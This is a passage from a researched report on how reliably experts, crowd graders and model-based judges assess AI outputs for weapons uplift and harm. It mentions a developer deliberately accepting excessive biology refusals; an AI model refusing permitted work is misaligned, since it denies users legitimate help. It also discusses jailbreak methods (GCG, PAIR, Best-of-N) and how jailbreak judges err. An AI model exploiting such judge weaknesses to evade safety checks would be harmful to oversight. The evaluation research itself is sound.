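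The grading instructions may have encouraged this. Graders had to assume at each stage that every earlier stage had succeeded, and operational experts scored only the non-scientific side. They therefore reached the final questions after assuming throughout the form that the science worked. Those questions covered the whole plan, but someone without a biology degree has little basis for marking it down because the biology is wrong. This explanation fits the numbers, though the team did not test it. If it is right, the two panels gave honest answers to slightly different questions, as the graders of the bread recipe did in the first section.

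The technical and operational experts disagreed about which radiological plans were better, although their estimates nearly matched when averaged across both kinds of plan. Technical experts put the chance of delivery at 28% for plans written with the model from the start and 17% for plans revised with it, while operational experts put it at 21% and 28%. Operational experts also gave revised plans higher delivery estimates in chemistry and biology, where technical experts saw practically no difference. Revised plans had gone through an extra four-hour session, so the operational experts may have been rewarding more thorough logistics, whether or not the model supplied them.

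Past plots provide a rough check on which group was right. In another part of the study, the team counted plots in a database of incidents involving terrorists and other non-state groups. None of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent had caused 100 or more casualties, nor had any of 42 radiological plots. Of 387 chemical plots, 11 had, or about 3%. The technical experts' 2.6% for biology is in line with this record, while the operational experts' 19.6% is far above it.

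Both panels put the success rate of radiological attacks at 21%, well above the historical record. None of the 42 past attempts succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. This does not prove the experts wrong, because past plotters had no AI model and nobody knows how the plots that police broke up would have ended. But both panels may have been too high by a factor of three or more on the question where they matched exactly. The study's reliability test used the lower of the two panel averages, so the gap between the panels also affected the result.

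In the same study, experts also judged whether the model's instruction reached the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. They said it met or exceeded that level for 69% of the model-assisted plans in chemistry and 19% in biology. Because different specialists graded each field, the published figures don't show whether the model was much better at chemistry or the chemists were easier to impress.

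Radiological and nuclear plans are easier to compare, since largely the same technical experts covered both. The figures were 68% for radiological plans and 26% for nuclear plans, and in this case the difference probably comes from the plans. The high chemistry rating was also accompanied by an 11% estimate for delivery. Experts can consider instructions excellent and still expect the person following them to fail, which is another reason they disagree when asked a single question about "danger".

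### Discarding the scores that disagree

Gary Ackerman, a co-author of the Amazon study, led a smaller grading exercise the year before. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave an open-source model 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats. Fifteen experts rated 942 of its answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, the chance that a user would accept the answer, and "safety", where a higher score meant more dangerous. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 answers, which works out to three to six ratings per answer.

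That is enough to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, but the team did not report any agreement coefficient. For each answer and each scale, the team found the median score, discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from it (2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10), and calculated a new median from the remaining scores.

The rule works well enough when one grader makes a mistake. If the scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3 and the rule deletes the 9. But if three experts score an answer 1, 5 and 9, they disagree about as much as three people can, and the rule hides their disagreement by deleting the 1 and the 9. If four experts score it 1, 2, 8 and 9, the median is 5 and the rule deletes all four scores.

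Ackerman and colleagues report that the medians moved by less than 2% with or without this step, so it had little effect on the study's conclusions. This doesn't show that the experts agreed, because removing scores from both sides of a median barely moves it. They also mention an alternative, a Delphi process, in which experts see each other's scores and reconsider. That takes more time, and it brings the scores together for reasons that may have little to do with who is right. With either method, the experts' first scores are the useful ones for measuring agreement.

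Some of the disagreement probably came from the rubric, which gives a safety score of 8 to an answer that would pose harm if shown to part of the population, "such as experts or rank amateurs". An answer that would help an expert finish a difficult step may be useless to an amateur, and an introduction for amateurs would not help an expert. Two graders could therefore agree about who could use an answer and still differ on whether it deserves an 8.

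The acceptance score has a similar flaw. Ackerman and colleagues describe it as the expert's estimate of whether a general user would accept the answer, but the experts were given a scale for how likely they themselves would be to accept it. A microbiologist might reject an answer that a beginner would find convincing.

The experts distinguished correct answers from dangerous ones, giving 88% of answers at least 6 out of 10 for accuracy but only 18% at least 6 for danger. Accuracy and danger might have been expected to go together more closely, because the team had chosen prompts that an ordinary search could not easily answer. The share of answers that counted as a concern depended on how the team combined the scales. At the stricter of its two cut-offs, 10% of answers were high on danger, accuracy and completeness, while 47.6% were high either on danger or on both accuracy and completeness.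 In the breakdown by topic, between 76% and 94% of answers met this looser test in each of nine topics. Those figures cannot average 47.6%, so the team either made an error or used two definitions.

### What developers publish about their experts

Controlled studies of weapons planning with AI help go back to at least 2024, when OpenAI published an experiment with 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4 as well as the internet. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan with the internet alone or with the internet and an AI model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least as large would occur 64% of the time if the model made no difference).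 Gupta and colleagues, who summarise both studies, write at one point that OpenAI's work had no control group or randomisation, but it was a randomised trial, as their own table correctly lists it.

Results like these depend on how reliably the experts scored the plans. Random error spreads out the scores within each group, which makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect. If the scores had a reliability of 0.4, the difference, measured in standard deviations, would shrink to 63% of its true size (the square root of 0.4). A study would then need 2.5 times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting it. With 15 teams, RAND could have missed a fairly large effect, so its null result is weak evidence that the models of 2023 were harmless.

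Later exercises often used very small panels. In Amazon's 2025 evaluation of its Nova Premier model, three experts scored answers to 120 prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial on weapons. It has no entry for the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, although OpenAI's 2024 study seems to qualify. Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, and the consultancy Deloitte graded it.

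Anthropic used more experts for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. More than 12 experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and their median rating of its uplift was 2 out of 4, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the model's tests. The summary describes that rating as a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time but does not consistently produce new insights.

A median is a poor measure of how much experts agree. The median of 12 ratings would be 2 if all 12 experts chose 2, but also if seven chose 2 and five chose 4. Those two results would mean very different things to a company deciding whether the model was safe to release. Reporting how many experts chose each rating would distinguish them without revealing anything about weapons.

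There may also be too few experts for a count of how many agree to mean much. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's conclusion on chemical and biological risk rested mostly on the model failing to impress human testers. Possibly fewer than ten experts took part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

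Three experts is a very small panel for a judgment on which experts differ. If 30% of qualified chemists would say that the model gave serious help, a random panel of three would have a 34% chance of including none of them, compared with just over 1% for a panel of 12. Another objection in the critique is that Anthropic did not ask outsiders to check its finding that the model had not crossed the line for novel weapons. Outside organisations did test the successor, Mythos 5.2.

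OpenAI published its biology results for the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that both models met the High threshold for biology and chemistry and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. thezvi doubted that the models deserved the Critical label in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's account of a test in which OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try a version of Astra without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to see whether someone without specialist knowledge could get ideas for new biological threats from it. OpenAI published one overall verdict from the pair, that the model "shows weakness" at this and struggles to combine known biology into anything creative or novel.

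OpenAI had good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of the model's better ideas would itself be dangerous. But readers can't tell from a joint verdict whether the experts agreed from the start or one persuaded the other. The experts also wrote the prompts whose answers they judged, so a difference between them could have come from better questions rather than stricter standards. Having the experts separately rate a fixed set of answers before they talked would solve both problems.

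SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the same model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capabilities. This conclusion is similar to that of OpenAI's two experts, but SecureBio asked broader questions and used mainly standard tests, so the similarity doesn't measure agreement between graders.

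Expert graders also have to judge answers from models that now outperform them, at least on written questions. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an earlier OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists then assessed the model's answers to sensitive questions by hand. An expert who finds an unfamiliar claim in such an answer may take it for an error, or trust it because the rest of the answer is right. Two experts with different gaps in their knowledge will disagree about some answers, and an average score would not show these disagreements.

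Gupta and colleagues cite a broader finding from STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Its developers checked companies' model reports against the standard and found that none met all its criteria.

### The same transcripts, opposite verdicts

In April 2026, the New York Times unintentionally ran something close to a second grading. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an investigation by Gabriel J.X. Dance, drew on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model, said the model gave him answers to questions he had not thought to ask. He found its cunning "chilling" and considered the safeguards the company added afterwards insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied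 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that alarmed him.

The companies disagreed. Google said its own biology experts had reviewed the Gemini conversations, which came from an older model, and judged the information publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI said one ChatGPT example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act.

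The Times also showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted a do-it-yourself attacker could build a virus at all, but worried about experienced people using AI.

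The experts were often answering different questions. Google's reviewers asked whether the information was already public, while Anthropic's objection was about whether someone could act on it. Kuhn and Palacios focused mainly on skilled attackers, whereas many company thresholds concern what a novice could do. All of them could be right, because a transcript can contain only public facts, be useless to a beginner and still save an expert some time.

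Some experts disagreed even when they were answering the same question. Esvelt thought that a biologist could fairly easily turn one of Claude's answers to harmful use, and Sanderford disagreed. Another scientist, who was anonymous, asked a Google system for a laboratory protocol and received 8,000 words. He thought the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Google's general position was that the conversations lacked enough detail to cause harm. More careful definitions would not settle these disagreements, because the two sides make different predictions about what a person could do with the text.

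Each side also had reasons to favor its own conclusion. The companies were judging their own products. Esvelt has warned about synthetic biology for years and had consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Times was suing OpenAI over copyright. Relman could not name the company or the model, so nobody outside could check his verdict against the transcript. The seven experts had no common rubric or scale, and the Times did not report how many of them found each transcript dangerous. The episode is good evidence that qualified people can differ strongly about weapons advice, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

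Companies often refuse more than they consider dangerous, so blocking an answer doesn't prove that it was dangerous. Sanderford said that Anthropic had deliberately accepted some excessive refusals in biology as a precaution. Google said its newest models would refuse the "more serious" of the questions, including the one that produced the 8,000 words, but that doesn't necessarily mean Google considered the answers dangerous.

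By September the argument had widened to the chatbots' effect on overall risk. enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek report on a later Times analysis, quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy as calling the net effect of current chatbots on biosecurity "relatively limited". He was more concerned about specialised models trained on genetic data. Endy and Relman, both at Stanford, struck very different tones, but their views may not conflict. A model can produce a frightening transcript without changing the overall risk much if few people have both the wish and the means to use it.

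### Why an exploit is easier to grade than a plan

Cyber graders have a simpler task when an AI agent produces a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. Evaluators can copy the target onto an isolated network, hide a random string in a file that only a successful intruder could read, and let the agent try. If the agent returns the string, it got in. Another laboratory with the same target can run the same code and should reach the same verdict, so agreement between human graders hardly matters for judging whether the exploit works. A panel reading a weapons plan, by contrast, can only estimate whether the plan is correct.

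Even after running the code, someone has to decide whether the test copy was as well defended as a real system, whether the flaw was new, and how much credit to give an agent that stopped one step short. No test program can determine what counts as "hardened" under OpenAI's Critical level. When a person has to judge from the record how close a failed attempt came, cyber grading has the same problems as biology grading.

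Experts can also disagree about how severe a software flaw is, even when they have the exploit. Security teams commonly score severity from 0 to 10 using a public standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data is exposed, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The same answers always produce the same score, so any disagreement comes from the answers.

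Two analysts who disagree on one CVSS question can give the same flaw different severity labels. Suppose an attacker can easily exploit a flaw over the internet, without an account or any action by a user, and can then read and alter all the system's data or shut the system down. The flaw scores 9.8, which is "critical" because it is at least 9.0. If a second analyst decides that a user would first have to click on something, the score is 8.8. If the second analyst instead thinks that the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, the score is 8.1. Both of these lower scores are labeled "high".

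A working exploit can resolve the first of those disagreements, because analysts can run it with no user present and see whether it succeeds. It helps less with the attacker's conditions, which depend on how other people have set up their systems. So even when every exploit works, developers who use severity scores as evidence of danger still need to know how consistently analysts answer the questions.

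Experts cannot test a weapons plan by carrying it out, as they can an exploit, and Gupta and colleagues call their experts' estimates "projective rather than empirically grounded". Even a harmless trial of the instructions would be slow, and its result, unlike an exploit's, would depend on who did the work. A skilled technician might succeed with poor instructions, and a careless one might fail with good ones.

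OpenAI's newer biology tests use the cyber approach where possible. Turner describes one, Bio-Probe, that uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The academics already know the outcome, so the evaluators can score the estimate without asking a panel. Human experts could take the same test, and their results would show whose forecasts deserve more weight when they disagree about a weapons plan.

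In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology. A computer measures how well the method predicts results the model has not seen, and OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately. This separation is sensible because graders can disagree about novelty without making the accuracy score less reliable.

The third test simulates several weeks of laboratory work. Sequitur Research, an outside group, had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation, design the experiments and recover from its mistakes, with no human guidance after the start. The simulation can record whether the modification worked, but it assumes a well-equipped laboratory, which an attacker may not have. OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold yet for how much success in the simulation would be a concern.

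## How reliable are crowd graders?

The platform Prolific recommends paying crowd workers about $12 an hour, far less than a weapons expert would cost. The agreement researchers report depends heavily on how they choose the workers and process their answers.

### From sign-up to majority vote

Researchers recruit crowd graders on sites such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk and restrict who may take the task by, for example, country, first language or field of study, which workers usually report themselves. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several, crowd workers who claimed expertise in English got 68.5% right and those who claimed none got 69.0%. Students recruited locally got 80.8%. The paper suggests that workers may have misunderstood what Prolific meant by expertise. Someone who ticks "biology" might have a doctorate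 or a school certificate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore calls for developers to state their graders' specific qualifications.

Crowd workers often have to pass a short quiz on items whose answers the researchers have already decided. A quiz of ten yes/no items with a pass mark of eight screens out about 95% of people who guess, but 38% of workers who are right only 70% of the time still pass. Quizzes raise measured agreement partly by removing careless workers, but also by removing careful ones who read the rubric differently from its author. If the author is wrong about what makes an answer dangerous, the quiz selects graders who share the mistake.

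Researchers hide test items with obvious answers among the real ones and drop workers who miss them, because a few people clicking at random can lower agreement a lot. If 15% of workers click at random, flagging outputs as often as everyone else, a kappa of 0.5 among the attentive workers falls to about 0.36 for the whole group.

Test items with obvious answers do not catch workers who paste everything into a chatbot, since the chatbot gets those items right. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats such workers as a threat to label quality. They can also inflate measured agreement, because five workers who consulted the same model will mostly agree, even though their labels are in effect a single opinion.

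Three to five workers typically label each item, and the majority verdict becomes its label. Voting helps if workers are right more often than wrong. When each is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if a plausible mistake fools most of them, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

A majority label of "harmful" from three graders also does not show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. For *WildGuard* (2024), a project on tools that screen AI outputs, three annotators labelled each item, and the researchers dropped items on which no two agreed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 on whether the model had refused and only 0.50 on whether its response was harmful.

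In *PsyGUARD* (2024), a dataset on suicide risk in counselling, the researchers returned any batch with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.6 to the annotators for revision until it passed. Because every batch had to pass, a kappa above 0.6 is weak evidence of how often the annotators agreed at first. *HarmPot* (2024), which rated the potential of social media posts to cause harm offline, raised agreement from 0.25 to 0.53 by merging overlapping categories and clarifying the guidelines. The researchers then decided not to push for higher agreement and to publish each annotator's labels.

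Agreement among crowd graders can be low even with good quality checks. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency. In that study, 468 Prolific workers graded 900 responses, with about five workers per response. The researchers included attention checks and asked workers to explain the problems they found. Krippendorff's alpha between each worker's score and the average of the others was 0.32. The researchers suspected that workers knew too little about the subjects or spent too little time on each task.

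### Error or information?

The remaining disagreement could come from carelessness or from sincere differences about what is unsafe, and three to five labels per item are too few to tell which. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They dropped 19 raters for problems such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

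About 60% of those ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Raters answered 16 questions, on matters from serious harm to political bias and brand endorsements, and a single yes made the rating "unsafe". A rater who ticked yes by mistake on 2% of the questions would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters across ages, genders and ethnic groups to see whether background mattered, and found that some characteristics mattered more than others. Latino raters agreed with one another most when measured by inter-rater reliability, but white raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer, which does not correct for chance.

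DIVE, a successor dataset, covers AI-generated images instead of chatbots. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 Prolific workers in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 images with their prompts. Overall reliability was 0.24, even after the team excluded workers who failed attention checks. However, the team had deliberately favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed on, so the figure applies to hard cases.

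Raters' backgrounds had a modest effect on their scores. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter. The gaps by gender and ethnicity narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

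Rastogi and colleagues also divided each group's agreement with itself by its agreement with outsiders. The highest ratio was 1.39, for Black raters aged 18 to 27. If their agreement with outsiders was near the overall figure of 0.24, their agreement with each other was only about 0.33. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to exist even among people of similar background. Background could still affect results. In simulations of five-person panels judging the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else passed as safe.

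People who treat disagreement as error can reduce it by averaging more ratings. If one rater's reliability is 0.24, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.61 for the average of five raters and 0.9 for 29. People who treat disagreement as information reply that the average describes only the mix of people in the pool, and that a different mix would give a different average. Rastogi and colleagues take this view, arguing that a single "correct" label often hides valid interpretations. Aroyo and colleagues broadly share it, but concede that they need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and badly designed tasks.

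In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labelled ten texts that were easy for AI models to agree on and ten that were hard. Two labels for the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ when the text was hard, so some of the disagreement came from the texts. But the crowd agreed less with other human coders than those coders did with each other, on easy and hard tasks alike, which looks more like error by the crowd workers.

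Another test is whether scores rise as the content gets worse. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) applies measures of this kind to the DIVE ratings and to 107,620 comments that people had rated for toxicity. If one group scores everything a point higher but its scores still rise with severity, its members are probably applying a stricter standard. If its scores barely change with severity, its members may not be paying attention.

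*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap et al., 2026) built on the DICES prompts but used three AI models as raters instead of people, and reported an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.87. That figure measures agreement among the models, and people might still disagree about the same prompts.

The public has a good claim to be asked how much risk from weapons advice is acceptable, because that is a question of values and the public would bear the risk. But whether a set of instructions would work is a factual question, and averaging the answers of people who cannot know will not help. Their age or ethnicity also gives them no special insight into it.

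### RAND's non-expert graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mainly about prompting model-based judges, also tested how well people without specialist training could match expert scores on two of its four datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Reference score | Non-expert graders | Non-expert error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 school essays | Combined score of two or three experts, 1 to 6 | Three administrative assistants, 47 essays each | 0.159 |
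| BioTAQ | 48 AI answers to specialised biology questions | Average of three biologists with doctorates | Three research assistants, all 48 answers | 0.187 |
| TwistDNA | AI agents' attempts at computational biology tasks | Score from one of three biologists, 0 to 6 | None | None |
| HarmBench | 596 AI responses to harmful requests | Sum of three people's 0-or-1 labels | None | None |

The error is the normalized mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a grader's score and the reference score as a share of the scale. An error of 0.159 on the essays is about 0.8 of a point, and an error of 0.187 on a biology question with ten points to check is nearly two points. Wrongly giving one point and wrongly withholding another cancel out in the total score, so the assistants probably misjudged more individual points than that.

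The 95% intervals were 0.135 to 0.182 for the essays and 0.156 to 0.222 for biology. As usual, these leave out the uncertainty from the choice of graders, who may have differed a lot. When the team's regression accounted for differences between graders, the baseline error for biology fell from 0.187 to 0.137, which probably means one assistant was much closer to the experts than the other two. The model-based judge in the same comparison had a significantly lower error on the essays and about the same error on biology.

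The six assistants were RAND employees on their normal pay, not crowd workers, and the team used no attention checks. The report's main text describes instructions that discouraged web searches, but according to the appendix, RAND neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of the internet or AI tools. If an assistant asked a chatbot about the biology, the result does not measure what a layperson knows.

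The larger problem is that the biology assistants hardly needed to know any biology. For each question, specialists had listed 1 to 22 points, and the assistants marked which ones an answer contained. An answer with every listed point and one ruinous mistake could still get full marks. The 0.187 is useful evidence of educated laypeople's ability to apply an expert's checklist, but a poor guide to how they would grade without one.

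HarmBench shows how disagreement between graders can be counted as a degree of danger. Dev and colleagues added up the three labels for each response and treated scores of 1 and 2 as partial success in getting the model to misbehave. But a score of 2 could also mean that the model fully complied and one grader misread the answer.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of uplift

Graders agree more easily on whether a model complied than on how harmful its answer is, as the *WildGuard* kappas suggest. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the researchers agreed on whether the model had refused for 89.7 to 95.3% of responses. Discussing the definitions first can also help graders agree on harm. Three researchers did so for *Code Red!* (2025), then independently labelled 1,000 responses to programming requests on a four-level scale and reached an alpha of 0.95.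 They were not lay graders, but a layperson can also learn a clear definition of refusal.

Spotting a refusal does not help a layperson check the technical content. Three people who have never baked would all see that the model in the first section answered the question about bread, but probably none would notice the wrong oven setting. If a model answers 90 of 100 dangerous requests and half of the answers contain a fatal mistake, lay graders who flag every full answer agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but their precision, the share of flagged outputs that are dangerous, is only 50%. These graders would rate a model that answers everything with confident nonsense as more dangerous than one that refuses half the requests and answers the rest correctly.

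Trained raters and crowds also differ on safety in general. In DICES, the crowd's majority verdict differed from the label of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts alone called 30% unsafe, and the crowd alone called 4% unsafe. If the experts labelled half the conversations unsafe, as the sampling seems to have intended, the crowd missed 30 of every 50 that the experts called unsafe. In DIVE, the crowd was often more worried than the raters trained in safety policy, who missed many images that the crowd considered biased. So crowds are not reliably stricter or more lenient than trained raters. Rastogi and colleagues could not tell whether training or personal background explained the gap, because they had no demographic data on the trained raters.

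Direct comparisons of crowd graders with specialists on technical content come mostly from health advice, which researchers can safely show to laypeople. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their field. Specialists agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, compared with 50% by chance. Ten Prolific users per field then made the same choices.

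Lay users and specialists can be compared through a model-based judge, which matched the lay choice 80% of the time and the specialists' choice 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health. If each figure counts one verdict per question, the two groups disagreed on between 4 and 14 of the 25 dietetics questions and between 5 and 15 of the 25 mental health questions. The specialists' comments may explain why. For example, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms.

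Laypeople can also trust a wrong answer as much as a right one. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, complete and trustworthy as answers from doctors.

*Assessing the Quality of AI Explanations of Atrial Fibrillation* gives some reason to doubt that crowd workers are the best judges of whether a novice could act on an answer. Raters with no medical training scored AI explanations of the heart condition higher than cardiologists did on how well the explanations identified what patients should do and helped them do it. The cardiologists considered the explanations accurate but incomplete, and unclear about how to put the advice into practice. Laypeople may not notice that an answer omits a step, although they can tell whether they understand the steps it gives.

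## How reliable are model-based judges?

Some comparisons of model-based judges with people have found agreement of about 90%, while others have found accuracy little better than chance. Much of the difference comes from which outputs were checked. A judge that recognises plain refusals will score well on a sample full of them, but a finding of a breach depends on the outputs the judge has flagged, which are harder to judge correctly.

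### From a prompt to a verdict

To grade the bread answers with a model-based judge, an evaluator would send it one prompt per answer. Each prompt contains an instruction (rate how well a beginner could follow this answer), a description of each score from 1 to 5, the user's question and the answer. The judge returns a score, often with a short reason. The evaluator then chooses a cut-off, perhaps 4, and flags every answer that scores at least that high. Only the question and answer change between prompts, so grading 10,000 outputs takes hardly more human effort than grading ten.

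Some judges are general chat models that follow a grading prompt. Others are smaller models trained only to grade, using labelled examples.

Developers usually validate a judge by having people label a few hundred outputs, running the judge on the same outputs and reporting how often its labels match theirs. *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a study of how well such checks work, notes that some developers first tested their judges on about 600 human labels and did little to check whether the results held up under other conditions. Other teams then use the judge on newer models, different subjects and deliberately provoked outputs, where the original agreement figure may not apply.

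### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested how judges perform under those conditions. The researchers gave 100 of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set to four models that anyone can download (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B). They used five methods to get answers: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N.

A judge called StrongREJECT scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only responses that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid for another 4,272 through Labelbox, a commercial labelling service whose workers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They rechecked 90 of the Labelbox assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

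The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages must be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. Swapping the counts instead would also fix the arithmetic, but it would contradict the paper's statement that there were fewer responses at each higher score. If the harmless scores, 1 and 2, together held only 22% of the responses, score 2 could hold at most 11%, so scores 3, 4 and 5 could hold at most 33% in total, not the required 78%. People therefore judged about four in five of StrongREJECT's flags to be false alarms.

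The researchers then tested four other judges, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half of these were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama's responses to direct prompting and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

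Moving the cut-off would not have helped much. The researchers measured how often JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which does not depend on any cut-off. For Llama's responses, this happened 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack method. Chance would give 50%.

Errors like these can make an attack look much more successful than it is. Researchers usually count a request as a success if the judge flags any response to it, and Best-of-N can collect up to 10,000 responses per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will flag about ten of those 10,000 even when the model never fulfilled the request, and the request will count as a success. In one comparison in the audit, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any method, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's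 precision.

That correction can only lower a success rate. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT judged safe, so the audit could not find harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is actually harmful.

### Judges that agree and are wrong

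An obvious remedy is to use several judges and trust them when they agree. The audit tested this with a concordance score for each response:

S = 1 − H(p)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that flag the response. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a 3–1 split scores 0.19 and a 2–2 split scores 0. On several of the 100 requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

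The researchers also found that at most one of the four judges was right on 971 responses, or 35% of the balanced set. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, each with an accuracy between 53% and 57%, this would have happened on only 22 to 27% of responses. When the other three judges were all wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's fell from 59% to 30%.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a misleading response can mislead any reader. But at least two of the four judges are built on Meta's Llama models, and judges with a common origin probably make some of the same mistakes. A second judge therefore adds less evidence than a fully independent one would, especially if it comes from the same family of models as the first.

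The researchers responded by publishing two datasets, one of the hard cases and another, ReliableBench, of the 41 requests that the judges handled best. Keeping only those requests raised average accuracy to 70%. Scores on ReliableBench are more trustworthy, but it leaves out the subjects on which judges fail, and a dangerous output could just as easily concern one of those subjects.

### How far the headline holds

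The paper concludes that judges do little better than chance in adversarial settings. This is true on the balanced set, but that set is very hard because the researchers included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Half of those responses were harmless, so StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50% on the set however good it was, and any judge that makes similar decisions will also score near 50%.

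A judge that fails this test can still agree with people most of the time. Suppose one response in ten gets past a first filter, and a judge is right about 57% of those and 99% of the rest, which are mostly refusals. Its overall accuracy is about 95%. Validating this judge on a mixed sample would give 95%, while the audit would give 57%. The lower figure is more relevant to a claim that a model has crossed a red line, because such claims aren't based on refusals.

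Errors in the labels do not explain the result, because a perfect judge would still score about 95% if 5% of the labels were wrong. But the boundary between harmful and harmless was less clear. A response that appeared to engage with the request but gave incomplete information could get a 2, while one that gave some relevant information with incomplete instructions got a 3. Each judge also had its own definition of harm, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements over definitions.

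The labels also measured compliance, not correctness. Labellers could mark a response as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice or its code would not run. A judge would have scored higher by mistaking nonsense for expertise than by noticing the mistakes and rating the response harmless. The audit may therefore overstate how well some judges assess uplift, although its choice of responses made the test hard for all of them.

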